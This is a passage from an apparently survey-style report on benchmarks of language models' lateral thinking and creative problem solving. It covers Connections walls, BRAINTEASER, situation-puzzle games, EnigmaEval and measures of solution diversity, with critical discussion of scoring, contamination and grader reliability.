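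The extended version lowered the top score only temporarily. In an early set of Mazur's results, on 601 puzzles, o1-pro led with 82.5. By December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro Preview had scored 96.8. The latest scores a search found are from June 2026, when The Aggregate Digest (2026), a newsletter that follows AI leaderboards, listed GLM-5.2 at 92.7 and Sherlock Think Alpha at 92.5 under "NYT Connections Older Models". That list covers older models, so it isn't a guide to the current best score.

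The 2024 studies are therefore a poor description of what models can do now. Samadarshi and colleagues concluded that solving Connections takes a range of knowledge that models at the time had not fully mastered, but within about a year the best models had more or less mastered it.

### Irrelevant clues

Researchers sometimes call any useless information a red herring, whether or not it suggests a wrong answer. *MultiZebraLogic* (Bruun and Smart, 2025) tests models on zebra puzzles, in which the solver uses clues such as "The police officer lives to the left of the nurse" to work out who lives in which house. The paper adds what it calls red herrings, such as the information that the person who plays handball knows that snails are molluscs. Under the definitions used here, these are only distractors, because they do not suggest a wrong house for anyone.

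On the largest puzzles, with four objects and five attributes each, adding five irrelevant clues lowered the accuracy of the reasoning model o3-mini by 15 percentage points, to 42%. The standard error is 7 points, so the true effect could be quite small. Averaged over all puzzle sizes, the drop was about 3 points for o3-mini and about 2 for GPT-4o mini. Bruun and Smart think the irrelevant clues fully explain why o3-mini did worse on their puzzles than on an older set of large zebra puzzles, where it scored 88%. But 15 points is only about a third of that difference, so their new types of clue or the different mix of puzzle sizes probably contributed too.

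Some of Bruun and Smart's irrelevant clues look just like real ones. "The person with glasses does not live in house no. 1" has the right form, but glasses aren't among the things the solver has to place. Bruun and Smart found that no type of irrelevant clue confused o3-mini more than the others, even though clues like this should be more tempting than facts about snails. The damage seems to come from having more to read and keep track of, as with the extra objects in *MacGyver*.

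A solver can also ignore an irrelevant clue, since deleting the sentence about molluscs leaves the same puzzle. Churchill can't be ignored, because the word has to go in a group, so the solver has to find a second meaning for it. Mazur's trick words combine the two problems, since a solver should leave them out but may be tempted to use them. A model could do well on zebra puzzles with useless clues and still fall for every false group on a wall, so neither score can replace the other.

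### What near-saturation says about fixation

The title of Alavi Naeini and colleagues' paper states that large language models are fixated by red herrings. This no longer holds for all language models on puzzles of this kind. Connections setters deliberately include words that seem to fit several groups, and a model that scores above 90 can't be misled by them very often.

GPT-4 may still have been fixated in 2023, although the swapped walls are weak evidence for it. It had to answer almost at once, which is when a first association is most likely to determine the answer. A reasoning model can write down "historical figures", look for a fourth, find that the remaining words don't sort into groups, and start again. Longer reasoning may therefore give it time to recover from fixation without making it any less prone to fixation than GPT-4 was.

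Scores may also have risen because newer models know more phrases and trivia, even if red herrings mislead them as often as before. They may have seen the puzzles too, because websites publish the answers every day. Results on newly published puzzles help rule out prior exposure, but they can't separate better knowledge from a better ability to recover from red herrings.

Nobody seems to have published results for current models on the swapped television walls, and the scores might be too high to reveal much anyway. The length of the reasoning could be more informative. If a model solves both the original Churchill wall and the version with Le Marais, but consistently needs more tokens for the original, then the false group still hinders it. Researchers could also read the written reasoning to see whether the model tried the historical figures first.

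## Brain teasers that overturn the usual reading

A lateral thinking puzzle usually misleads through an assumption that readers add themselves, whereas a Connecting Wall misleads through the words on the board. *BRAINTEASER* (Jiang, Ilievski and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a man who shaves every day but keeps his beard long. Most readers assume that he shaves his own face, but then he wouldn't have a long beard. He is probably a barber who shaves other people.

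In another puzzle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays two days and rides out on Wednesday. Jiang and colleagues break this into five premises. The text states three, and the reader assumes the other two, that Wednesday is a day of the week and that two days after Friday is Sunday. The five can't all be true. The solution is to drop the premise that Wednesday is a day of the week, because here it is the name of the cowboy's horse.

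Both examples are sentence puzzles, in which the wrong assumption is about the situation. In a word puzzle, it is about a word, and the solver has to look at the spelling instead of the meaning. For example, the cheese that is "made" backwards is edam. Word puzzles may also be hard for language models because they process text as tokens rather than letters, so a wrong answer can come from poor access to spelling rather than fixation on the usual meaning.

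### How BRAINTEASER is built

Jiang and colleagues collected more than ten thousand puzzles from riddle websites. After removing duplicates and puzzles that didn't fit their definition, they had 373. They wrote two more versions of each, for a total of 627 sentence puzzles and 492 word puzzles, or 1,119 items.

Every item is a multiple-choice question. For sentence puzzles, each wrong option overturns a harmless premise and keeps the misleading one. In the cowboy puzzle, the wrong options are that he spent the two days in bed and that Friday and Saturday were holidays. Neither solves the puzzle, because both still treat Wednesday as a day of the week. COMET, a program that generates everyday inferences, produced candidates for these options, and people revised them. For word puzzles, the wrong options are related words, such as *mozzarella* when the answer is *edam*. The last option is always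 "None of the above", which is correct for 6% of the questions.

The two extra versions help detect answers that a model has memorized. A semantic reconstruction rephrases the question but keeps the answer. A context reconstruction uses the same trick in a new situation, so the answer usually changes.

| Version | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | What part of London is in France? | The letter N |
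| Semantic reconstruction | Which area of London is inside France? | The letter N |
| Context reconstruction | What part of Korea is in China? | The letter A |

A model that has only memorised the original should fail on the Korea version. Three people checked a sample of 102 items and judged that 97% of the context reconstructions kept the original reasoning.

Jiang and colleagues report an item score, which counts each item separately, and a group score, which counts a puzzle as solved only if the model gets all three versions right. Random guessing gets about 25% on the item score but only about 1.6% (one in 64) on the group score.

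### People, ChatGPT and GPT-4

The table also includes results for two newer models, taken from *Weak-eval-Strong* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). All figures are percentages, and no model was given worked examples.

| Solver | Sentence: original | Rephrased | New context | All three | Word: original | Rephrased | New context | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 90.7 | 90.7 | 94.4 | 88.9 | 91.7 | 91.7 | 91.7 | 89.6 |
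| ChatGPT (May 2023) | 60.8 | 59.3 | 67.9 | 39.7 | 56.1 | 52.4 | 51.8 | 29.3 |
| GPT-4 | 93.5 | 89.9 | 83.4 | 75.1 | 71.2 | 65.9 | 56.1 | 41.7 |
| Llama 3 (70 billion parameters) | 89.3 | 87.6 | 86.4 | 75.7 | 72.0 | 72.0 | 69.7 | 49.2 |

The human row comes from three expert annotators and only 102 items, so small differences from it mean little. By 2024, GPT-4 and Llama 3 had roughly caught up with the annotators on single sentence items but were still about 20 points or more behind on word puzzles.

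Jiang and colleagues take the drop from item scores to group scores as a sign that models reason inconsistently. Part of the drop is expected, because the group score requires all three versions of a puzzle to be right. If ChatGPT's results on the three versions of a sentence puzzle were unrelated, it would get all three right 0.608 × 0.593 × 0.679 = 24% of the time. Its actual score was 40%, so it tended to get the versions of a puzzle right or wrong together. People's group scores drop little mainly because their item scores are close to the maximum.

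ChatGPT did better on sentence puzzles rewritten in a new context than on the originals, the opposite of what would be expected if it had memorised the originals. Jiang and colleagues explain that some of the rewritten puzzles are easier. Their new version of the barber puzzle asks how a man can go to a football team every day without playing football, and the answer, that he is a coach, is fairly obvious.

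GPT-4 shows the reverse pattern. It scored 10 points lower on sentence puzzles in new contexts than on the originals, and 15 points lower on word puzzles, although people found the new contexts no harder. We would expect this drop if GPT-4 had memorized some of the originals. The drop is more striking because GPT-4 wrote the first drafts of the new contexts. Llama 3 lost only two or three points. Altering a classic riddle until its famous answer becomes wrong tests memorization more directly.

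Jiang and colleagues also tested whether everyday knowledge hurts performance. RoBERTa, a small language model, scored 43% on sentence puzzles. A version with extra training on commonsense facts scored 39%, and a version trained by a related method called CAR scored 11%, well below the roughly 25% expected from guessing. The CAR version therefore seems to have preferred wrong options, which fits the view that fixation results from knowledge. But many of those options were based on COMET's suggestions, and the model may have preferred them because they resembled the statements its training had rewarded.

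Changing the prompt also affected scores. Llama 3's overall score on word puzzles rose from 71% to 80% when Chen and colleagues added five questions and answers from an unrelated puzzle game to the prompt. They describe this as eliciting lateral thinking, but the examples may only have indicated what kind of question would follow.

### A competition with 182 participants

*SemEval-2024 Task 9* (Jiang, Ilievski and Ma, 2024) describes a competition that used the same puzzles and drew 182 participants. The organisers released about 80% of the items, with answers, for competitors to train on. The hidden test had 120 sentence items and roughly 100 word items.

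The best system got 98.3% of the sentence items right, missing two, both context reconstructions. The best word-puzzle systems reached 99.0%. Systems scored 100% only on particular versions of the items, such as the originals.

The team that won on sentence puzzles used DeBERTa, a model with under a billion parameters, which it had trained on the released puzzles. The same team ranked only sixteenth on word puzzles, where the best systems with a published description mostly prompted large models such as GPT-4. Training on a few hundred examples is unlikely to have given a small model a general talent for lateral thinking. Jiang and colleagues expect that most of the tricks appear in both the training and test items. They add that with so many entries and so few test items, some system was likely to score very high.

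A trained system may also have learned to tell right answers from wrong ones by their style, since the right answers to the original puzzles came from riddle websites, while many wrong ones started as COMET's output. Running the winning system with the questions hidden would show whether it did.

Most of the competing systems did worse on context reconstructions than on the other versions (80% of systems on sentence puzzles and 70% on word puzzles). Like GPT-4's results, this suggests that systems solve familiar puzzles more reliably than new puzzles with the same trick.

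### Insight or recognition?

The hard part of the cowboy puzzle is thinking of Wednesday as a name. The multiple-choice version lists that idea among the answers, so the solver only has to recognise it, as with the saucepan that could replace a hammer.

Because the multiple-choice format shows models the solution, wrong answers are more informative than right ones. A model that reads that the horse is called Wednesday and still picks the holidays has failed to recognize the solution. But we can't tell whether a model that picks the horse would have thought of it alone. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the format makes the task easier and lets models choose correctly for the wrong reasons.

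In a small open-ended test, people and ChatGPT wrote their own answers to 30 context reconstructions, and three experts marked them from 0 to 5. People averaged 2.64 and ChatGPT 2.62, whereas people had led by more than 25 points on the multiple-choice version of such puzzles. The near-tie suggests that much of the human advantage lay in recognising a good explanation. The marking slightly favoured ChatGPT, because people left 18% of their answers blank, and a blank earned 0 while a nonsensical answer earned 1.

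Multiple choice has the advantage of settling which answers count. For example, a cowboy could also ride in on Friday, leave on Sunday, come back on Monday and leave again on Wednesday, staying two days each time. In an open-ended test, a grader has to decide whether that answer earns full marks. The rubric in the small experiment gave 4 points to a sensible answer that differed from the gold answer. Another approach is to grade the method as well as the answer.

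### Recovering a hidden story

Situation puzzles, also known as turtle soup, test whether a solver can find an explanation without seeing it first. A host knows a whole story and tells the players a strange fragment of it. The players ask questions, which the host answers with "yes", "no" or "irrelevant", until somebody can tell the full story. In one puzzle, a hunter takes careful aim and fires, realises his mistake seconds later, and is dead within minutes. His mistake was firing in snowy mountains, where the noise set off an avalanche, but a player who assumes that he hit the wrong target will ask who was shot.

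In *LatEval*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2023) automated the game by having one language model host while another played. They collected over 2,000 puzzles in English and Chinese and kept 325, after removing unsuitable ones and those that models could solve without asking questions. The host was GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, with the full story in its prompt. The player could ask up to 20 questions before giving its version of the story.

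The main score, answer consistency, is the share of a story's key clues that appear in the player's final answer. With GPT-4 as host, GPT-4 scored 34% on the English puzzles, GPT-3.5 scored 17% and Claude scored 15%. A story has about four key clues, so even GPT-4 usually recovered only one or two.

Huang and colleagues also measure how varied the questions were and whether they touched on the key clues (58% for GPT-4). They conclude from the gap between 58% and 34% that models fail to get the essential information from their own questions. Some of the gap comes from how the two figures are measured, because a question can touch on a clue and still get an uninformative "no".

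Their measure of variety is

divergence = 1 − average over all pairs of questions of (shared words / all distinct words),

after removing common words such as "the". If one question contains *hunter*, *hit* and *person* and another contains *hunter*, *hit* and *animal*, they share two of four words, so their divergence is 0.5. "Was he shot?" and "Did a bullet kill him?" share no words and count as completely different, although they ask nearly the same thing. The most varied questions in English came from Baichuan-chat-13B, which scored 91% on divergence and 7% on answer consistency. Variety is clearly a poor substitute for insight here.

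### Can a language model host the game?

A single false answer from the host can send the player in the wrong direction. Huang and colleagues had people check the hosts' answers. With GPT-4 as the player, 98.4% of answers were correct when GPT-4 was the host and 89.8% when GPT-3.5 was. If the errors are independent, a ten-question game has no false answers about 85% of the time with GPT-4 as host, but only about 34% with GPT-3.5. A player that loses a game hosted by GPT-3.5 may therefore have reasoned well from false answers.

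*TurtleBench* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2024) tests only the host's job of judging players' guesses. It draws on an online game with 32 stories in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the judge, and players complained that its judgments were unreasonable. The benchmark consists of 1,532 guesses from that game, labeled by human annotators. The tested model reads the whole story and says whether each guess is correct. Because it never has to find the hidden explanation itself, TurtleBench mostly tests careful reading, even though the material comes from lateral thinking puzzles.

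GPT-4o judged 87.7% of the guesses correctly, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 87.5%, and the reasoning model o1-preview 84.4%. o1-preview sometimes read too much into a detail, for example deciding that a child disliked school because he walked into the lift absent-mindedly. These figures understate how well the models would host a real game, because Yu and colleagues had first removed about 2,700 guesses that every model judged correctly. Including them, GPT-4o would be right about 96% of the time, which is close to what Huang and colleagues found for GPT-4.

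### Harder stories and newer models

Chen and colleagues' SPLAT benchmark has 975 situation puzzles, grouped into three levels of difficulty based on ratings from about 55 people per puzzle. WizardLM-2, an open model, acts as host and judges whether the player's story matches the reference answer. The player has 15 rounds. GPT-4 solved 71% of the easy puzzles, 37% of the medium ones and 17% of the hard ones, and had the best average of the seven models tested.

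SPLAT also has a combined score that rewards speed:

score = (100 / N) × Σ (correct / rounds used),

where N is the number of puzzles and "correct" is 1 or 0. Solving a puzzle in round 2 contributes 50 points to the average and solving it in round 10 contributes 10, so a lucky early guess is worth five times as much as patient questioning. GPT-4's combined score was 8.2.

Chen and colleagues argue that the host needn't be stronger than the player, because it is given the answer. This is reasonable for the final verdict, where WizardLM-2 agreed with people in 88% to 100% of cases. On questions during the game, it agreed with people 84% to 90% of the time, while people agreed with each other 93% to 94% of the time, and the extra disagreements accumulate over a game of a dozen questions.

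A player may also reach a different story that fits the fragment and all the answers so far. Chen and colleagues recognise this and suggest playing each puzzle several times and keeping the attempt closest to the gold answer. This gives the player more chances to find the gold answer but no credit for a different story. Their main results use only one attempt per puzzle.

Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *What to Ask Next?*, tested newer models on TurtleSoup-Bench, a set of 400 Chinese stories, each with an English translation. Puzzle designers wrote 100 of the stories for the benchmark so that models couldn't have seen them. Four experienced players averaged about 72% on a score that compares the final story with the reference answer. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored about 13 points lower.

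The same model played and hosted in each game, so a weak player also had a weak host. In one game, the hidden story was about someone who had promised to send help to coworkers stranded in the desert. The player asked four times whether the promise concerned an object, got "no" each time, and later asked about objects again. Zhou and colleagues call this a failure to prune, and it looks a lot like fixation. But when the player asked whether the broken promise had directly harmed anyone, the host said "no" even though the coworkers had died, which left the player little chance of working out the story.

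The host also tells the player when a question touches on a key clue. DeepSeek-R1 scored 57% on the new stories with these signals and 47% without them. Like Maier's hints, the signals show the player which ideas are worth pursuing, but the player still has to build the story.

### Puzzles that don't say what they are asking

Situation puzzles state what the solver has to explain, but many puzzles in a puzzle hunt, a competition in which teams work through a long series of linked problems, don't state a task at all. In a simple made-up example, a page shows six pictures and nothing else. The solver has to guess that they should name each picture and that the first letters of the names spell the answer.

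EnigmaEval consists of such puzzles, which combine text and images. According to Scale Labs' *ENIGMAEVAL*, the paper that introduced it, a typical puzzle takes a skilled team hours or days to solve. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes a normal set from beginner-friendly hunts and a hard set from events such as the MIT Mystery Hunt. Scoring counts only the final answer, which must match the reference answer exactly, so a model that works out the puzzle but misspells the answer gets no credit.

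The first models tested on EnigmaEval did very badly. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports that the best systems solved about 7% of the standard puzzles and none of the hardest. The leaderboard on Scale Labs' *EnigmaEval* page now shows quite different results.

| Model | Puzzles solved on one attempt |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 39.3% ± 2.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.1% ± 2.8 |
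| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 36.8% ± 2.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 25.4% ± 2.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 23.5% ± 2.4 |

The top three are too close to rank but well ahead of the other two. The leaderboard doesn't list separate scores for the hard set, but Epoch AI writes that frontier models still score near zero on it. If so, nearly all the progress has been on the normal puzzles.

Some of the progress could also come from models having seen the puzzles in training. Scale AI kept its collection private until July 2026, but the puzzles came from online archives that also contain solutions.

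### What each format counts as an insight

BRAINTEASER gives credit for choosing the right new reading from a list. LatEval and SPLAT require the player to produce a story and accept only the one the puzzle's writer intended, though LatEval gives partial credit for pieces of it. EnigmaEval scores only the final answer, which takes many steps to reach. A solver may need an insight about what the pictures are for, but it earns no credit unless the solver also reads every image correctly and completes the remaining steps.

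EnigmaEval is the only one of these benchmarks for which this report has scores from 2026 models, and those scores still differ clearly. BRAINTEASER's sentence puzzles left little room for improvement by 2024, when GPT-4 and Llama 3 already scored close to the human sample. On the interactive puzzles, 2025 models still trailed experienced players, though the size of the gap depends partly on the host.

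Differences in EnigmaEval scores don't necessarily reflect differences in lateral thinking. Claude Fable 5 may be ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 because it finds hidden connections more often, or because it reads diagrams better, knows more trivia or makes fewer mistakes over many steps. Scale Labs can narrow this down a little by running the same puzzles as human-made transcriptions, which removes most of the difficulty of reading a complicated page. Researchers could isolate the insight by telling the model what it has to do in each puzzle and measuring how many more it solves.

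## Measuring how many different strategies a model finds

Most of the benchmarks so far mark each answer as right or wrong, so a model can score well while using only one strategy. The water-jar problem with jars of 23, 49 and 3 units and a target of 20 has three short solutions: B − A − 2C, A − C and 3A − B. Suppose one model gives B − A − 2C in all ten of its attempts, while another uses all three solutions. Both models are always right, so pass@k is 100% for both. But the first model's answers give no evidence that it could reach 20 without jar B.

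Ten answers can also look more varied than they are. "Fill B, then pour off one A and two Cs", "49 − 23 − 3 − 3" and "start with the largest jar and remove 29 units" share few words but describe the same strategy. In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) tried several standard measures of text similarity and found that the results often didn't match people's judgments of whether two answers really differed.

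### From ten answers to one number

A measure of how many strategies a model finds needs four steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same problem.
2. Discard the invalid ones, because it is easy to be different by being wrong.
3. Group the rest by strategy.
4. Summarise the groups in a number.

Suppose a model gives ten valid answers to the jar problem: seven use B − A − 2C, two use A − C and one uses 3A − B. The simplest summary is the number of groups, which is three. But this treats a strategy that appeared once the same as one that appeared seven times, so researchers also calculate an effective number of strategies. If p_i is the share of answers in group i, the two usual formulas are

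entropy version: exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i)

inverse sum of squares: 1 / Σ p_i².

Both formulas give 3 when three strategies are equally common, and 1 when every answer uses the same strategy. With shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.802, and exp(0.802) is 2.23. The sum of squares is 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.54, and 1/0.54 is 1.85. The second formula gives a lower result here because squaring gives rare strategies very little weight. The sum of squares is also the chance that two answers drawn at random, with replacement, use the same strategy.

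The grouping can matter more than the formula. Grouping solutions by how many different jars they use merges A − C with 3A − B. Grouping them only by whether they use the big jar merges 3A − B with B − A − 2C. A stricter grader might split the seven B − A − 2C answers by whether they pour into A or C first.

| Grouping of the same ten answers | Groups | Entropy version | Inverse sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
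| 7, 2, 1 (by formula) | 3 | 2.23 | 1.85 |
| 7, 3 (by number of jars used) | 2 | 1.84 | 1.72 |
| 8, 2 (by use of the big jar) | 2 | 1.65 | 1.47 |
| 4, 3, 2, 1 (by order of pouring) | 4 | 3.60 | 3.33 |

The number of strategies found also depends on how many answers are sampled. A strategy that a model uses 5% of the time has a 40% chance of appearing in ten answers and a 92% chance in fifty, so counts are comparable only between samples of the same size. Discarding invalid answers makes the sample smaller, and a model with four valid answers can't show more than four strategies.

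None of these numbers depends on which strategy the model used most. If the model had used A − C seven times and B − A − 2C twice, it would have found the best solution far more often and received the same score. A diversity score therefore can't show whether a system missed a better alternative.

### Solving by insight or by trying everything

Han, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Creativity or Brute Force?*, studied what kind of strategy models use to solve puzzles. Their benchmark, BRAINTEASER, is unrelated to the lateral thinking benchmark of the same name. They took the 250 mathematics puzzles and 250 logic puzzles that users of the website Braingle rated hardest. Students from a mathematics club removed the ambiguous ones, leaving 242 mathematics puzzles and 236 logic puzzles.

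One puzzle asks for an eight-digit prime number made from the digits 1, 1, 3, 3, 7, 7, 9 and 9. The number must also be prime when reversed, and so must every pair of neighbouring digits in both directions. There are 2,520 arrangements, but the rule about pairs leaves only nine. For example, a 9 can only stand next to a 7, because 91, 39 and 99 aren't prime. Of the nine, only 97131379 and its reverse work.

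Han and colleagues define brute force as a simple, exhaustive search through the possibilities, and a creative solution as one that uses an insight to make the problem smaller. A solution can do both, as in the prime puzzle, where the solver still has to test the last nine numbers. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 judged whether each solution from seven models, including o3 itself, used brute force.

All seven models avoided brute force on a sizeable share of the puzzles, though their answers weren't necessarily right. They all also used brute force on some puzzles whose human solutions on Braingle rely on insight. The more capable models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did this much less often than the smallest one, a distilled Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters.

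Not all of these cases are missed alternatives, because the basic prompt asked only for a solution with its reasoning spelled out. A model that checked 2,520 arrangements had done what it was told. A second prompt warned that brute force would receive no credit. The paper's results section reports that this warning consistently reduced brute force, but its limitations section describes the effect as minimal.

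Some models may also have been unable to find the insight. Models used brute force more often on puzzles whose solutions they couldn't accurately summarise when shown them. Han and colleagues take this as evidence that the same limitation causes both failures. If so, the models probably couldn't have derived the creative solutions to those puzzles, although the same pattern would appear if those puzzles were harder in general.

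Hints raised o3's accuracy only from 79.6% to 82.8% on the mathematics puzzles and from 68.4% to 70.0% on the logic puzzles, so o3 rarely failed only because it lacked the idea in the hint. The study can't show how many strategies o3 could find for a puzzle, because it classified individual solutions and didn't compare repeated attempts at the same puzzle.

### Banning techniques one at a time

Repeated sampling may never produce a model's second strategy if the model strongly favors the first. *Benchmarking Language Model Creativity* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced denial prompting to force a change of strategy. GPT-4 writes a program that solves a problem, then lists the techniques it used, such as a for-loop or recursion (a function that calls itself). The procedure picks one of these techniques at random, forbids it, and has GPT-4 solve the problem again, repeating this up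 to five times.

The resulting dataset, NeoCoder, contains 199 problems from the programming competition website Codeforces, all of the lowest difficulty. Each problem comes with its growing list of bans and 30 correct human solutions. The score, called NeoGauge, is the average over all problems of

A program that obeys every ban and passes the tests is scored by the share of its techniques that appear in none of the human solutions. Any other program scores 0.

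A program therefore scores 1/3 if it is correct, obeys the bans, and uses three techniques, one of which does not appear in the human solutions. A program that fails the tests scores 0, however unusual it is. The table gives GPT-4's results.

| Bans | Problems | Obeys every ban | Obeys and is correct | Techniques not in human solutions | NeoGauge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 199 | 100.0% | 16.2% | 4.5% | 1.0% |
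| 1 | 199 | 75.4% | 8.1% | 11.9% | 1.4% |
| 2 | 198 | 46.0% | 3.6% | 11.5% | 0.9% |
| 3 | 194 | 33.0% | 1.6% | 12.4% | 0.5% |
| 4 | 176 | 26.1% | 0.0% | 13.2% | 0.0% |
| 5 | 97 | 14.4% | 0.0% | 15.3% | 0.0% |

Lu and colleagues see the rise from 4.5% to 15.3% as evidence that models look for more creative solutions under unusual constraints. But this column includes programs that fail, and with four or more bans, every program either failed the tests or broke a ban. Even before any bans, GPT-4 solved only 16% of the problems, so it had few working strategies to replace.

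The techniques are also more fine-grained than strategies, so a program can change technique without changing strategy. For example, a program that adds the numbers from 1 to 100 with a for-loop can be rewritten with recursion and still add them in order. Gauss's pairing trick is a different strategy, but it needs only an addition and a multiplication, so NeoGauge could give it no credit while rewarding the recursive version.

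The human comparison has a similar weakness, because people wrote their solutions without any bans and may have left out recursion only because a loop was easier. GPT-4's programs also determined the bans, so other models had to avoid techniques that GPT-4 used but that they may not usually use themselves. NeoCoder seems to measure how well a model programs under awkward restrictions more than how many approaches it can find.

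### Asking for a solution unlike the known ones

Mathematical competitions are a better source of distinct strategies, because contestants often publish several solutions to the same problem. Ye, Gu and colleagues (2024) built CreativeMath from these competitions in *Assessing the Creativity of LLMs in Proposing Novel Solutions to Mathematical Problems*. Their test has 400 problems, 50 from each of eight competitions ranging from a middle-school contest to the International Mathematical Olympiad. The model receives a problem with one or more human solutions and has to write a different solution. Some problems appear more than once, with different numbers of solutions shown, which makes 605 test cases.

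A solution counts as different if, for example, it uses geometry where the known one uses algebra, relies on different assumptions, applies to a wider class of problems, or is much simpler or more complex. Three language models grade each solution. All three must mark it correct, and at least two must mark it different.

| Model | Correct | Correct and different | Share of correct solutions that are different |
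|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 69.9% | 66.9% | 95.8% |
| Llama 3 (70 billion parameters) | 58.8% | 48.8% | 82.9% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 59.8% | 44.6% | 74.6% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 30.1% | 49.5% |
| DeepSeek-Math (7 billion) | 38.4% | 12.6% | 32.8% |

GPT-4o and Llama 3 were about equally accurate, but Llama 3 produced a different solution much more often. GPT-4o also had the highest published score of the ten tested models on MATH, a standard set of competition problems. Accuracy was therefore a poor predictor of variety among these 2024 models.

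However, a solution marked "correct" could still rest on a faulty argument. The marking prompt checks whether the new solution leads to the same result as the known ones, and the tested model has already seen that result.

This may affect the finding that correct solutions to harder problems were more often different. The share that differed rose from 55% in the easiest competition to 83% in the USA Mathematical Olympiad, and Ye and colleagues suggest that difficult problems push models to be more creative. But Olympiad problems usually ask for a proof, so the "result" is often given in the question, and an invalid proof is likely to look different from the valid ones. *DeepMath-Creative* (2025), which tests models on constructive mathematical problems, reports that performance fell sharply as problems became more complex, and attributes the successes on easier problems to models recombining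 memorised patterns.

Ye and colleagues also report that about 95% of the different solutions were unlike any human solution in the collection, and conclude that models can go beyond existing human knowledge. But in 400 of the 605 test cases, the model had already seen every human solution collected for that problem, so any solution that differed from those automatically counted as unlike any in the collection. The 95% figure is therefore weak evidence of new mathematics.

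A smaller comparison covered 17 cases in which eight models had all found a different solution. Llama 3 and Yi-1.5 used the same approach in only one case (6%), while GPT-4o and Mixtral did so in eight (47%). Asking several models may therefore be an easier way to collect strategies than asking one model repeatedly.

### Ten answers to one request

NoveltyBench comes closest to following the four steps, but it counts different answers, which can come from the same strategy. Zhang and colleagues wrote 100 prompts that should get varied answers, such as "Tell me a riddle" and "What's the best car to get in 2023?", and took another 1,000 from conversations with ChatGPT. They sampled ten answers per prompt from each of twenty models at temperature 1.

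Two answers count as different if someone who has read one would probably benefit from reading the other. A story retold with new character names therefore counts as the same answer. The researchers labelled 1,000 pairs by this rule and trained a small language model to group the rest. On 100 further pairs, the model agreed with people 79% of the time according to the paper's main text, but 71% according to its appendix. The jar example suggests that grouping errors could change a score considerably.

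Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave an average of 1.8 distinct answers out of ten, and GPT-4o gave 2.9. GPT-4o named the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid in all five published samples when asked about the best car. Smaller models were often more varied. The 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 gave 5.7 distinct answers, compared with 3.0 for the 27-billion-parameter version.

Variety alone can come from poor answers, so Zhang and colleagues also calculate the utility of the ten answers to a user who might stop reading at any point:

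utility = (1 − p) / (1 − p¹⁰) × Σ p^(i−1) × (quality of answer i if it is new, otherwise 0).

Here p is the chance that the user asks for another answer, set at 0.8. A separate model rates quality from 1 to 10. A model that gives the same perfect answer ten times gets a utility of 2.24 out of 10. Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters gave the highest number of distinct answers, 6.7, but its utility was 2.81. The 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 gave 3.2 distinct answers and had a utility of 3.39.

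Zhang and colleagues then tried other ways to get more varied answers from GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 2.0 Pro. Rewording the prompt or telling the model to be original helped only slightly. But when the models could see their earlier answers and had to give another, they became about as varied as a group of eight people who all co-wrote the paper. The models could evidently produce these alternatives, even though they rarely did so in independent samples.

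### Originality, quality and *MacGyver*

The novelty measure that Padmakumar and colleagues applied to *MacGyver* also takes quality into account, but it scores one answer at a time. If o is the originality of the answer's wording and q is its quality, both from 0 to 1, then

novelty = 2oq / (o + q).

The score is low if either originality or quality is low. An answer with originality 0.9 and quality 0.1 gets 0.18, whereas the ordinary average would be 0.5.

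All five models scored below the reference solutions to the *MacGyver* problems. For five-word sequences, the best model, OLMo-7B-Instruct, averaged 0.56 and the references averaged 0.73. Padmakumar and colleagues also tried denial prompting on OLMo-7B-Instruct. For three rounds, they had GPT-4o identify the reasoning steps in each plan and then forbade the model to reuse them. Quality fell from 0.62 to 0.56, and novelty also fell. The same method slightly raised novelty in stories and poems.

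Padmakumar and colleagues attribute the drop to degenerate outputs. The task may also contribute. A poem has many possible metaphors, but someone with four objects and a jar of cookies may have only one or two plans that work, and forbidding the steps in those plans leaves only bad ones. Designers of diversity tests for practical problems should therefore first check that a second solution exists.

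### Variety without a goal

Divergent-thinking tests avoid this difficulty because they have no goal that an idea could fail to reach. Someone listing uses for a brick, for example, can always add another. *PainterBench* (Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender, 2026) adapts a drawing test of this kind for current models. The model receives a canvas with a fragment of a shape and has to turn the fragment into the most original drawing it can. It draws lines, circles and other shapes by calling software tools, looks at the result after each turn, and decides when to stop.

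Fourteen models each made five drawings from each of 30 starting shapes, for a total of 2,100 drawings. Twelve people rated how creative and how recognisable each drawing was. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models averaged 0.56 for creativity, compared with 0.41 for a sample of 300 human drawings. GPT-6 Astra scored highest for creativity, at 0.81. But the models' drawings were less recognisable than the human ones (0.45 compared with 0.53).

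A drawing can't be wrong, even if the object in it is unidentifiable, so no drawings need to be discarded before counting ideas. When Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender told GPT-5.6 Luna what to draw, its recognisability score rose from 0.33 to 0.51. The model could evidently draw more recognisable things, but the original instructions hadn't asked for them.

The ratings also don't measure repetition, because people judge each drawing separately. GPT-6 Astra drew a snail in 36 of its 150 drawings, and Mistral Large 3 drew a robot in 75. Even if Mistral's other 75 drawings had each shown a different subject, its effective number of subjects would be 3.9 if calculated as the inverse of the sum of squared shares. The entropy formula would give 17.3, and a plain count would give 76. When one idea dominates and many others appear once, a model can look repetitive or inventive depending on the formula.

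### Is one good method enough?

A solver that always answers A − C has an effective number of 1, but it has missed nothing. A benchmark that rewards variety for its own sake would score a solver higher for sometimes using a longer method. Zhang and colleagues accept part of this objection. They point out that medical and legal uses depend on consistent answers, and that a person asked repeatedly about the best car would probably keep naming the same one.

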